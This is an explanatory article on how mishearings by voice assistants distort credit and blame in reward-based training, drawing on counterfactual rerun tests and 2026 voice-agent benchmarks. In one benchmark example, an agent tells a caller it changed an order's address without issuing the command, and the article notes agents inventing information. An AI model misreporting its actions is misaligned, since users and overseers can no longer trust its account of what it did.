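# Speech recognition errors and the assignment of credit and blame when voice assistants learn from rewards

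## How a caller's words become a training signal

A voice assistant is a computer program that carries out tasks through spoken conversation, such as changing a booking or cancelling an order. Developers can improve one by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards those that led to higher rewards. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decision led to the reward. Speech recognition errors make this harder because the part of the assistant that chooses the reply may not receive the words the caller said. A low score at the end of a call can mean that the assistant chose a bad reply, or that it chose a sensible reply to incorrectly transcribed words.

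A mishearing is any difference between the caller's words and the words the system recognized. Semafor's *AI customer service is not ready for prime time* describes a small case from June 2026. A reporter tried to order merchandise by voice at a New York pop-up run by ElevenLabs, a company that makes voice models. The system had trouble finding the reporter's account under "Rachyl" because it had recognized the name as the more common "Rachel". The two names sound alike, so the audio alone could not have shown which spelling was right, though a list of account holders might have.

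Now consider an invented call. A caller says "I'd like to cancel order fifteen, please", and the assistant's speech recogniser writes "fifty".

### From sound to action

Many voice assistants are cascaded pipelines. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for voice agents from the software company ServiceNow, defines a cascade as a chain of separate speech-to-text, language-model and text-to-speech components. The speech recogniser (often called ASR, for automatic speech recognition) turns the caller's audio into a transcript, in this example "I'd like to cancel order fifty, please". The language model receives the transcript but not the audio. It issues a tool call, a structured command to other software, here an instruction to the shop's database to cancel order fifty. The database cancels the order and returns a confirmation. The model then writes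 "I've cancelled order fifty for you", and a speech synthesiser reads the sentence to the caller, who may or may not notice the number.

Each of these steps can leave a record. LiveKit runs a platform for building voice agents, and its documentation page *Agent insights*, from October 2026, lists what its cloud service collects by default: audio of both sides, turn-by-turn transcripts, tool calls, and a trace with a timed entry for every stage of the pipeline. For the invented call, the recording would contain "fifteen", while the transcript, the tool call and the assistant's reply would all contain "fifty". Because the three text records agree, somebody would have to listen to the audio to discover the error.

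The audio is also the easiest part to lose. Developers on LiveKit can turn off the recording and keep the transcript, and the service deletes everything after 30 days. If noise cancellation is on, the recording contains the caller's audio after filtering, so any word the filter damaged is also damaged in the recording. Amazon's chatbot service Lex sends transcripts of audio input to one storage service and the audio itself to another, according to AWS's *conversationLogSettings*. A team that builds its training data from the transcripts alone can't tell that the caller said "fifteen".

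Some assistants have no separate recogniser. They use a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio, so any mishearing happens inside the model. Their logs can be harder to interpret. LiveKit's *Data hooks* warns that without a separate recogniser, such a model's transcripts may be incomplete or may arrive after the agent has replied. A transcript that arrives after the reply cannot be the text the model acted on.

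### Word error rate and key entities

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. It adds up the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides the total by the number of words the caller spoke (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" in "I'd like to cancel order fifteen, please", it gets one of seven words wrong, a word error rate of about 14%. If the caller speaks 200 words over the whole call and the recogniser gets the rest right, the same mistake gives a rate of 0.5%, which looks excellent. Dropping "please" instead would give the same error rates.

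"Fifteen" is a key entity, the literature's term for a name, number, date or code that the task depends on. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that a confirmation code with one wrong character is useless to the caller, even though it scores almost perfectly on word error rate.

*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Besimple AI, shows how much rankings by word error rate and by recovery of exact values can differ. The researchers collected 300 recordings of people reading workplace passages that contained 1,482 exact values, then ran 19 recogniser set-ups on them. The rank correlation between word error rate and values recovered was −0.28, whereas it would be close to −1 if word error rate were a good guide. The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, came twelfth in recovering exact values and got every value right in only about half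 of the recordings. Even the best systems got at least one value wrong in 31.3% of the recordings.

An ordinary service call is probably easier to transcribe. The passages held about five values each, many of them web addresses, commands and file paths, whereas plain numbers, dates, amounts and measurements were recognised correctly 93.7% of the time. The recognisers also had no customer list or other context. On the other hand, the speakers were dictating deliberately, and the benchmark's makers had rejected poor recordings, while a service line has to handle callers with poor audio. The correlation also differed in an earlier version of the benchmark, where it was −0.73 with 12 systems and a scoring method that penalised harmless differences of format. It is safer to conclude that word error rate is too weak a guide to how well key entities are recognised to replace counting them directly.

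Researchers do count errors in important words directly. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, the share of entities in which the recogniser got any word wrong. For the order-fifteen sentence, that rate is 100%. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) counts errors in sums of money separately because those errors cost money in a negotiation. A transcript is only indirect evidence of what an agent understood, so the same study also examined the agents' replies to a caller who says "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". An agent that then named 18,500 had understood the correction. Some replies contained no amount, or only a counteroffer, and so didn't show whether the agent had understood.

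These errors affect how well the assistant does its task. In *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark of speech that switches between languages, the assistant's answer got worse about 40% of the time when switching led to an error in a key entity, compared with a base rate of about 5%.

### A goal the assistant cannot observe

Because any transcript may be wrong, researchers have long modelled spoken dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a series of decisions in which each action affects what follows and the decision-maker sees only evidence about the true state of things. For Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, the hidden state consists of the caller's goal, what the caller really said last, and the history of the conversation. The processed speech is a noisy observation of that state. The system keeps a belief, meaning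 a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every turn by Bayes' rule. If the goal stays fixed during the call, the revision comes down to this:

new belief in a goal ∝ P(observation | goal) × old belief in that goal

Suppose the recogniser favours "fifty" over "fifteen" by 0.6 to 0.4, but order fifty arrived last month and order fifteen is still in the warehouse, so the system starts with a belief of 0.8 in fifteen and 0.2 in fifty. Multiplying these beliefs by the recogniser's scores gives 0.32 for fifteen and 0.12 for fifty, so the updated belief in fifteen is 0.32/0.44, or 73%, although the top line of the transcript reads "fifty". The system can do this only if it keeps the recogniser's second guess. For that reason, Keizer, Gašić and colleagues, in *Modelling User Behaviour in the HIS-POMDP Dialogue Manager*, used the whole list of alternatives with their confidence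 scores. A cascade that passes a single line of text to its language model discards the other alternatives. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) still use this framework in *SpeechGym*, an environment for training voice agents, treating the caller's audio as an observation and the company's database as the hidden state.

### Rewards, preferences and graders

An assistant's dialogue policy is the part that chooses what to say or do next. In current cascades, this is the language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its expected reward.

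An outcome reward is one score for the whole conversation, given at its end. *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, by Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, describes a telephone experiment in which callers looking for a restaurant or pub in Cambridge pressed 1 at the end if they believed they had succeeded and 0 if not. The reward was 20 for a success or 0 for a failure, minus the number of turns. An eight-turn call therefore earned 12 if the caller pressed 1 and −8 if the caller pressed 0. SpeechGym's outcome reward is stricter about facts and does not depend on the conversation's length. It multiplies together several yes-or-no checks, such as whether the database ended in the right state, so a single failed check makes the whole score zero.

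A turn-level reward scores a single turn or action. Fan and colleagues add 0.1 for every tool call that executes, subtract 0.1 for every one that fails, and give the outcome reward at the last step. Two failed conversations can then receive different scores if one of them got further.

A preference label records that one of two responses is better, without giving either a numerical score. For instance, an annotator who sees the transcript "cancel order fifty" might compare "I've cancelled order fifty" with "Did you say fifteen or fifty?" and mark the one they prefer. Developers can use many such labels to train a reward model, which predicts ratings or preferences and then supplies the reward. They can also train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, as *Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?* (2026) did in one stage of training a speech synthesiser.

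The grader, which produces the score or label, may be a caller, an annotator, a language model or an automatic database check. Bogavelli and colleagues check task completion with software that compares a digital fingerprint of the final database records with that of the correct ones. Such a check would catch the wrongly cancelled order fifty, but only because the test's writer knows that the simulated caller wanted fifteen. In a live call, nobody has written down the right answer in advance, so the score has to come from the caller or from a person or model working from the logs.

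Companies already train assistants on records of real conversations. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent on 4,270 past conversations, with language models as graders. About a quarter of the factual claims in the human operators' replies were not fully supported by the records the agent could access, so the researchers checked each claim before rewarding the agent for repeating it. In a live trial, the new agent raised the share of conversations that closed without a human operator from 63.3% to 80.8%. The researchers tracked repeat contacts separately, because a conversation may close without resolving the customer's problem. The study covered only text support. Over the telephone, a speech recogniser's transcript would replace the customer's own typing, and the effect of that change on training can only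 be inferred from this study by analogy.

### Which turn, and which component

Suppose the order-fifteen call ends badly, either because the caller notices the confirmation and hangs up or because the wrong parcel arrives a week later. Credit assignment then has two parts.

One half of the problem is assigning credit over time. The call had a greeting, a request, a cancellation and a goodbye, and a single score at the end does not show which of them mattered. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring the individual turns of long tasks, treats this as the long-standing difficulty of reinforcement learning with delayed reward, and adds turn-level feedback to the final outcome. There is plenty of work on this half. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, includes 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026.

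The other half of the problem is working out which part of the pipeline was at fault once the turn is known. It may be the recogniser, the language model or something else. Engineers face this question outside training too. LiveKit's *Streamline troubleshooting with Agent Observability* describes finding the root cause as the hard part of a failed conversation, and lists the model, transcription, the network and turn detection (judging when the caller has finished speaking) as possible causes, alone or in combination.

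Guesses about which component caused a failure can easily be wrong. *How Robust R U?*, an older Amazon benchmark by Kim, Liu and colleagues, tested a model that tracks what a customer wants, such as a hotel's area and price. The tracker scored 90.8 out of 100 for filling in the customer's requirements on written conversations from another dataset, but only 43.2 on the output of a speech recogniser, which made errors such as turning "price range" into "pressure engine". On human transcripts of the same spoken conversations, it still scored only 48.6. Most of the gap therefore came from differences other than recognition errors, including the looser style of speech and a different city.

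A method that assigns credit only over time would trace the failure of the order-fifteen call to the turn with the cancellation, and make the language model less likely to cancel the order named in its transcript, as it did there. The same kind of recognition error can also cause a wrong decision to be rewarded or a failed call to be recorded as a success.

The design of Fan and colleagues' SpeechGym limits which components can cause an error. Only the conversation with the caller is audio. Tool calls stay as text, so an order number cannot be garbled on its way to the database. If the number in a tool call is wrong, the model either misheard it or made a reasoning error. In a cascade, comparing the recording with the transcript can often show which happened, but a speech-to-speech model may leave no transcript that reflects what it heard.

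## What it means for a mishearing to cause a failure or disguise a success

One wrong word, "fifty" for "fifteen", can lead to four quite different results, depending on which orders exist and what the assistant does next.

In variant A, the shop has no order fifty. The tool call returns an error, the assistant says it can't find the order, and the caller gives up. Without the audio, the log seems to show a policy error, because the language model tried to cancel an order without checking that it existed.

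In variant B, order fifty exists and the caller wants to keep it. The assistant cancels it, and the order system reports no problem. If the caller hangs up without noticing the wrong number, the call is logged as a success. This is a false success, because order fifteen is still on its way and the caller has also lost order fifty.

In variant C, the assistant reads the number back ("Order fifty, is that right?"). The caller says "No, fifteen", and the assistant cancels the right order.

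In variant D, the assistant looks up the account, finds that order fifteen is the only one still open, and cancels it. The caller is content. A grader who later reads the transcript sees a request to cancel order fifty and a cancellation of order fifteen, and marks the call as an error.

| | Recorded as a success | Recorded as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Caller got the right order cancelled | C: the assistant reads the number back | D: the assistant works out the right order, but the grader reads "fifty" |
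| Caller did not | B: the assistant cancels order fifty | A: the order system finds no order fifty |

A mishearing is fatal if it makes the conversation fail, as in A and B, and recovered if the conversation succeeds despite it, as in C and D. Both terms describe the actual result for the caller, which may differ from what the record shows. In B the record makes a failure look like a success, and in D it makes a success look like an error. In A the record correctly shows a failure but points to the wrong component as the cause.

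Some evaluators would not count variant C as a success. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) graded a text chatbot for employees and passed a request only if every turn that served it went well. If an employee got the answer after rephrasing the question, the request still failed, because the employee had to deal with a bad reply first. By that standard, reading back "fifty" might make the call a failure. A mishearing counts as recovered here as long as the caller ends up with what they asked for, so the extra turn makes the call worse but doesn't make it a failure.

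A grader needs little more than the recording to expose a disguised result, because after hearing "fifteen" the grader can rescore the finished call. Showing that the mishearing caused the result is harder.

### Two tests of cause

The first-failing-stage test attributes a failure to the first component in the pipeline whose output was wrong. In variants A and B, that component is the speech recogniser. The test requires the audio and the logs, but no reruns. Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues (2022), in *FPI*, applied it to requests to Amazon's Alexa, but acknowledged that the failure point can be ambiguous unless someone corrects and reruns each component. Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, in *What Went Wrong and Why?*, used a similar rule for a robot that gave directions in an office building. When several components failed in the same turn, the experts recorded only the earliest failure to keep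 the task manageable.

The first mistake in a failed call may be harmless. If a call fails because the order system is down, the first error could still be a "please" that the speech recognizer dropped. Raters can instead look for the first mistake that mattered. For *τ-Voice*, a test of voice agents on simulated customer-service calls, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had two raters label the source and type of the first critical error in 91 failed calls. The raters agreed on 76 of the calls before discussing them. To call an error critical, a rater has to guess how the call would have gone without it.

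The corrected-transcript test replaces that guess with an experiment. The tester gives the assistant the right transcript, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the result changes. If Y is 1 when the caller gets what they asked for and 0 otherwise, the mishearing was fatal when

Y("fifty") = 0 and Y("fifteen") = 1

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, ran this kind of test on single requests, each of which called for one tool call or none. They gave the same language model the right text and the wrong text of each request, and scored the action it chose each time against a reference action. A request counts as preserved if the action is right both times, harmed if it is right only with the right text, rescued if it is right only with the wrong text, and a persistent failure if it is wrong both times. When they altered a number in each of 210 requests,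 the change harmed 51 and rescued 5.

Variants A and B would count as harmed and D as preserved, if the assistant handles a correct transcript well. Variant C doesn't fit the scheme because it needs a second turn. An assistant that stops to ask "Fifty?" would probably score as a failure, because it has made no tool call where the reference expects one.

### Where the tests disagree

The two tests give different answers when the call would have failed even without the mishearing. Suppose the order system rejects any cancellation without a postcode, and the assistant never asks for one. The caller says "fifteen", the recogniser writes "fifty", and the system rejects the assistant's attempt to cancel order fifty. The first-failing-stage test attributes the failure to the recogniser, but the corrected-transcript test does not, because the system would have rejected the cancellation of order fifteen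 too.

Even with correct text, the language model that Wang and colleagues tested chose the right action for only 82.3% of 594 requests. If the recogniser also mistranscribed a request that the model would have got wrong anyway, the first-failing-stage test would attribute the failure to the recogniser.

Correcting only the policy error doesn't make the postcode call succeed either, because an assistant that asked for the postcode would still have cancelled order fifty. If corrections are tested one at a time, neither component appears to be at fault, even though the call failed. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, call this kind of dependence entanglement, and they looked for it by trying corrections in combination. Their system captioned photographs in three stages. The first listed the objects and activities in the picture, the second composed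 candidate sentences, and the third ranked them. Paid workers corrected the output of each stage, and the researchers reran the remaining stages.

Correcting the word lists raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 68.0%. Correcting the final ranking raised it to 73.6%, and correcting all three stages raised it to 86.9%. The system's designers had expected the first stage to be most worth improving. A captioning system is only an analogy for a voice assistant, but the result suggests that the earliest faulty stage is not always the one to fix.

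The postcode call also shows that the corrected-transcript test is ambiguous. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as one whose correction turns failure into success when the later actions are also made correct. Under that definition the mishearing is decisive, because the adjusted assistant would ask for the postcode. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for tracing and repairing the failures of language-model agents, replaces one step and reruns everything after it. Under that method the mishearing is not responsible if the assistant still forgets the postcode in the rerun. Assuming correct later actions shows only that the call could still have succeeded. Rerunning the actual assistant shows what it would have gained from better hearing, which is what matters for training it.

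A second kind of disagreement arises when a competent policy would have checked the transcript with the caller. Suppose the account shows that order fifty arrived last month. It makes little sense to cancel a delivered order, but the assistant tries to and the call fails. Under both tests, the mishearing caused the failure. But if the tester leaves "fifty" in the transcript and replaces the assistant's action with a question, the caller says "fifteen" and the call succeeds. Correcting either the transcript or the action is enough, so the recogniser and the policy each appear fully responsible.

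Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes this double counting and divides the blame with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It adds the mistakes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the harm each one does when added. In the delivered-order call, the failure appears only once both mistakes are present. Each mistake is added second in half of the orders, so each gets half the blame. The blame is also split equally in the postcode call, because whichever mistake is added first does all the damage. Shah checked the method on artificial agent runs with known causes. In one run, two steps jointly caused the failure and received shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91. The split describes causes and does not settle whether the policy should also lose reward.

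The error analysis in *SpokenUS* (2026), which tested agents against simulated spoken users, found that agents tended to accept the recogniser's wrong values instead of asking for confirmation, especially when the speaker had hesitated or restarted. In *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), voice agents had to collect names, codes, dates and similar values from a simulated caller in 200 tasks. A matched text agent passed every task, which points to speech as a cause of the voice agents' failures. But success on the same tasks rose by 15 to 37 percentage points when the researchers told the voice agents to have values spelled out, read them back and correct them, so many of the failures were also caused by the agents' choice of strategy.

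Checking with the caller would not necessarily have saved a given call. In runs where agents chose their own strategy, they got the correct value for only 24–37% of the errors they checked. Ray and Barres report that agents often repeated the error or invented a replacement.

A mishearing can also cause a success by accidentally correcting the caller's mistake. Suppose a caller wants to cancel parcel fifty but misreads an old email and says "fifteen". If the recogniser mishears this as "fifty", the assistant cancels the right parcel. The first-failing-stage test applies only to failures, so it doesn't cover this call. The corrected-transcript test shows that the mishearing caused the success, as in the five rescued requests above. Nushi and colleagues saw the same effect in their captioning system. When they removed the wrong word "computer" from the word list for a picture of a teddy bear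 in glasses, the caption got worse, because the sentence-writing stage treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and mentioned a person instead.

Luck can also affect the rerun. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a failed call may succeed on a second try with nothing corrected. *CausalFlow* holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements rescues the run, which means that more attempts give more chances of a lucky rescue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark for diagnosing failed agents, added a control for this. They restore the state just before a chosen step, substitute a different action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the original action and subtract:

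causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The same subtraction would work for a transcript. If the call succeeds in four of five reruns with the correct "fifteen" and in one of five with the misheard "fifty", correcting the transcript raises the success rate by an estimated 60 percentage points. That estimate is rough because each version is rerun only five times.

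Randomness can also mislead testers who rerun one step at a time. Shah points out that rerunning an early, irrelevant step, such as the greeting, also lets every later step turn out differently, so the greeting can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a rerun still changes the result. In variant B, that might be the assistant's decision to cancel without asking, provided that it sometimes asks when that step is rerun. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the earliest decisive error, which would be the mishearing. Both rules use the same idea of cause, but an engineer following them would examine different components.

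### Why a conversation is harder to rerun than a request

With a single request, the tester changes the text, runs the model again and compares the two actions. In a conversation, the caller reacts to what the assistant says, so the rest of the log is no longer valid once the assistant's question changes. If the tester corrects the transcript in variant C, the assistant asks "Order fifteen, is that right?", but the caller's next line in the log is still "No, fifteen", which makes no sense as an answer. An assistant that received it might apologise or look for another order.

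Researchers working on other kinds of agent have faced the same problem. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, note that when a new agent behaves differently from the one in a recorded session, the recording does not specify the correct user response at every turn. Andrist and colleagues judged the captioning study's fix-and-rerun method unworkable for their robot's longer interactions because it requires simulating the system quickly enough to test corrections.

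The usual workaround for this is to have a language model play the user. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) keeps the conversation up to a chosen point and branches from there with new simulated replies, so the greeting and identity checks don't have to be regenerated each time. The results then depend on how realistic the simulated user is. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. A language model rated how similar their replies were to what the real person had written. The average was 53.2 out of 100 for single replies and 44.9 over three consecutive replies, so the simulation drifts further from the real person as it continues. In about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real one had never requested. These were typed programming sessions,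 and a simulated telephone caller might do better or worse.

Some faults in a simulated caller would bias the test in a known direction. Zhou and colleagues introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users and tested whether three existing sets of quality measures detected them. Each set detected five or six of the ten, and the combined scores even favoured users instructed to approve broken work. A caller like that would accept "I've cancelled order fifty", so a mishearing would appear to cause a failure where a real caller would have objected. By contrast, the caller in Ray and Barres's benchmark always cooperates and corrects a faulty read-back, so it would make recovery look easier than it is with people who are distracted or in a hurry.

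Instead of diagnosing existing failures, developers can create failures whose cause they already know. *ReCast* (2026) describes *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs made by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. A voice version could change "fifteen" to "fifty" in a successful simulated call. However, the collection would contain no lucky successes and no calls like the postcode example, where a second error would have been enough to cause failure by itself.

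The rerun must also restore the assistant's environment to its state before the error took effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against correcting the history without undoing the damage. In variant B, if a tester corrects the transcript after the cancellation, the assistant receives a request for order fifteen and a database in which order fifty has already been cancelled. That combination would not have arisen if the assistant had heard correctly, so the rerun has to start before the tool call. Canale and Soulis can do this because their agents work in a simulated back office that behaves identically every time, which a live order system is not guaranteed to do. Their software replays every recorded action and checks that each response matches the original exactly.

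Even a saved copy of a simulated system may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and compared each with the original run as it continued. When 5% of tool calls were set to fail, 9 of the 24 diverged from the original, and at a 20% failure rate, 20 did. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they all matched, and neither would comparing final scores, which were identical throughout. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers restored that as well, all 24 matched the original.

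## How often mishearing decides the outcome of a call

In one of the two main measurements from 2026, Ray and colleagues had people label what went wrong in failed τ-Voice calls. Mishearing was the first critical error in about a quarter of one group of failures and a third of another. The way the researchers chose those failures probably makes both shares higher than they would be across all failed calls. In the other, Bogavelli and colleagues used EVA-Bench to compare systems with better and worse recognisers, and then made the caller harder to hear. Neither study reran failed calls with the mishearing corrected.

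### The gap between voice and text

τ-Voice consists of 278 customer-service tasks from an earlier benchmark for text agents: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the caller, and a speech synthesiser reads its lines aloud. The three agents in the March 2026 paper, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, were all speech-to-speech models. In the clean condition, callers had American accents and waited their turn. In the realistic condition, they had varied accents and a noisy line with gaps in the sound, and they interrupted, coughed or spoke to someone else in the room.

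GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. In clean audio, Google's voice agent completed 31%, OpenAI's 49% and xAI's 51%. In realistic audio, they completed 26%, 35% and 38%. Most of each agent's shortfall against GPT-5 was therefore present already in clean audio. Mishearing can't explain all of that shortfall, because the voice agents ran on different models from the text agent. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, completed 54%, only three points more than the best voice agent in clean audio.

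The drop from clean to realistic audio is a fairer measure of the effect of mishearing, because the agent is the same in both conditions. On the retail tasks, the researchers also added one difficulty at a time.

| Retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
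| With harder turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but the drop was 18 points for xAI's agent and only one point for Google's. The score of Google's agent fell most with harder turn-taking, which can make a call fail even when the agent mishears nothing, for instance when it stops talking because the caller coughed.

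Differences of a few points mean little here. When the researchers pooled two runs of the retail tasks, OpenAI's clean score fell from 71% to 67.5%, so xAI's four-point gain from harder turn-taking may well be chance. The accent result has another weakness because each accent came with its own personality, as Bogavelli and colleagues point out. The synthesiser's instructions for one speaker, a man from Dhaka, also specified distracted, distant-sounding speech.

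### What went wrong in 91 failed calls

The raters labelled every failed call in two groups of tasks. "Voice-fragile" tasks (43 failed calls on 20 tasks) were ones that two text models both completed but most of the voice agents failed in clean audio. "Noise-fragile" tasks (48 failed calls on 19 tasks) were ones that most of the voice agents completed in clean audio but failed in realistic audio.

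| First critical error | Voice-fragile | Noise-fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made a logical error | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard the caller | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent did not respond | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller made an error | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Mishearing came first in 23% of the voice-fragile failures and 33% of the noise-fragile ones. These shares don't apply to all failed calls, because the selection rules for both groups favour failures that involve speech. The voice-fragile group leaves out every task that either text model failed, and those are the tasks where reasoning is most likely to go wrong in any medium. The noise-fragile group contains only tasks that became too hard when the audio got worse. The samples are also small, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 13% to 38% for the voice-fragile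 share and 22% to 47% for the noise-fragile share.

The boundary between the top two rows is also blurred, because Ray and colleagues count an agent's failure to ask for a spelling or confirm a detail as a logical error. If an agent mishears an email address and never checks it, a rater could reasonably choose either row. As in the delivered-order problem, the mishearing and the missing question are each enough to explain the failure. We can't tell how often this happened from the raters' initial agreement of 84%, because the researchers don't specify whether that figure refers to who made the error, its type, or both.

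Many of the mishearings happened during the identity check. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and they could do nothing else until they had verified the caller. Sierra, which developed τ-Voice, calls authentication the bottleneck for this reason. A wrong letter in a surname can therefore do more harm than a wrong item number near the end of the call, which may spoil only one request.

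A noisy call can also fail for reasons unrelated to mishearing, and someone who knew only that it was noisy and had failed might wrongly blame the noise. In one published example, a caller with a Sichuan accent rings from a busy street to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct her address. Google's agent gets her spelled-out name, postcode and house number right. It updates her profile, but then tells her it has changed the address on an order without having issued the command, and it never exchanges the puzzle. It makes only one of the four required changes.

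### Seven cascades and one correlation

EVA-Bench, from May 2026, tests voice assistants on 213 scenarios in airline service, healthcare administration and IT support, most of which require the caller to read out codes or identity numbers. The researchers gave text versions to three leading models and kept only the scenarios that at least one of them could complete. They then ran each scenario five times on 12 systems: seven cascades, three speech-to-speech models and two hybrids, which take in audio directly but use a separate synthesiser to speak.

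For the cascades, a language model judged whether the recogniser transcribed each key entity correctly. Mean accuracy on key entities correlated with task completion at r = 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of the entities right completed 37% of tasks on average, and the others completed 60%.

With only seven systems, a correlation of 0.93 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.99. A larger problem is that the systems differ in more than their recognisers. Scribe, which transcribed nearly every entity correctly, was paired with the language model Gemini 3 Flash and ran on a different platform from the other six. That cascade completed 74% of tasks, while a hybrid in which Gemini 3 Flash processed the audio directly completed 67%, so some of the cascade's success probably came from its language model.

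Two of the cascades allow a more controlled comparison, because both used the recogniser Nova-3 and had similar entity accuracy. The one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks, while the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%. The recogniser can't account for this 14-point difference, which is more than half of the 23-point gap between the cascades above and below 70% accuracy.

Some systems also stopped responding during calls. The cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 went silent in 381 of its 1,065 calls, against 117 for the one with GPT-5.4-mini, yet it completed more tasks. In five of the seven cascades, most of these silences followed a reply of fewer than five words, such as "Yes, that's correct". In the published figures for all seven, the share of calls that failed to finish properly had a correlation of about −0.58 with the share of tasks completed. That is weaker than the correlation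 for entity accuracy, but silence could still explain part of the difference between systems.

A silence may result from a mishearing, as when the recogniser returns no text for a caller's "yes". It may also occur when the recogniser transcribes "yes" correctly but the language model's answer is lost on the way to the caller. The benchmark's counts don't separate these two causes.

A system can seem to mishear more often than it does if its agent sometimes goes silent during calls. One cascade, which combined the recogniser Ink-whisper with Claude Haiku 4.5, verified the caller's identity in 65% of all calls but in 86% of the calls that finished properly. A developer who counted every failed identity check as a misheard name or code would have blamed the recogniser for many calls in which the agent had stopped talking.

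### Changing only the audio

The second EVA-Bench experiment gives better evidence about cause, because it compares each system with itself. The researchers reran 90 of the scenarios with a French-accented caller, with coffee-shop noise, and with both. Either change alone lowered the cascades' task completion by about 10 points on average, and both together lowered it by 19.

The speech-to-speech models lost just under five points on average with accent and noise together, though GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost nine. The two hybrids lost nine and ten. xAI's model lost 18 points in the τ-Voice accent test, so these results don't show that speech-to-speech models are generally robust to accents. The two benchmarks used different models and accents.

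How many tasks a cascade loses when the caller is harder to hear seems to depend mainly on the recogniser. With accent and noise together, the two Nova-3 cascades each lost 31 points, even though their different language models had put them 14 points apart in clean audio. The cascades built on Scribe and Parakeet, another recogniser, lost only five and six points, which is within the range of chance.

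This is the strongest evidence in either benchmark that mishearing causes calls to fail. However, the experiment varied the sound, which affects more than the transcript. Both Nova-3 systems also got worse at judging when to speak, so some of the 31 points may come from interruptions and silences. The experiment used only one accent and one kind of noise, and the accented caller had a different voice from the original caller.

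### When the simulated caller is at fault

An agent can also take the blame for a caller's mistake. In the τ-Voice labels, the simulated caller made the first critical error in 21% of the voice-fragile failures and 10% of the noise-fragile ones. All nine caller errors in the voice-fragile group were errors of reasoning or of following instructions. In four of the five noise-fragile cases, the caller hung up before the task was complete. Ray and colleagues report that callers often hung up early because they wrongly assumed the agent had finished. These calls still count as failures in the benchmark's scores, so using those scores as an outcome reward would penalize the agent for the caller's mistake.

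Bogavelli and colleagues tried to remove calls spoiled by the simulated caller before scoring. They used one automatic check for whether the caller had strayed from its instructions and another for whether the synthesised voice had said the important details correctly. In tests of four systems, 12.0% of trials failed because of the simulated caller and had to be rerun. This figure can't be compared directly with the τ-Voice percentages, which are shares of selected failures rather than of all trials.

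The caller's behaviour caused nearly all of the reruns. Among the 714 trials flagged for it, the caller ended the call too early in 64%, made a choice that contradicted its instructions in 53%, and left out necessary information in 29%. Many trials had more than one fault. Errors in the synthesised speech accounted for less than 4% of reruns, but they are the easiest to mistake for mishearing. If the script contains "fifteen" and the synthesiser produces "fifty", an agent that hears correctly will still cancel the wrong order.

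The τ-Voice caller is also unrealistically good at some things. It has a perfect memory and is more patient than real customers. It reads the agent's words as text, so it never mishears a question or a number that the agent reads back. Real callers sometimes mishear these, and the benchmark can't measure how often that decides the outcome of a call.

### Results from later in 2026

Voice agents improved quickly after these measurements. By April 2026, according to Ray and colleagues, a newer xAI model had reached 67% on τ-Voice, about 79% of what the best text models achieved. They attribute the 29-point jump in roughly two months to explicit reasoning, which earlier models lacked. If they are right, much of the earlier shortfall came from the lack of explicit reasoning rather than from mishearing. But the new model may also recognize speech better, and they had not yet published a comparison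 with cascades that might help separate the two effects.

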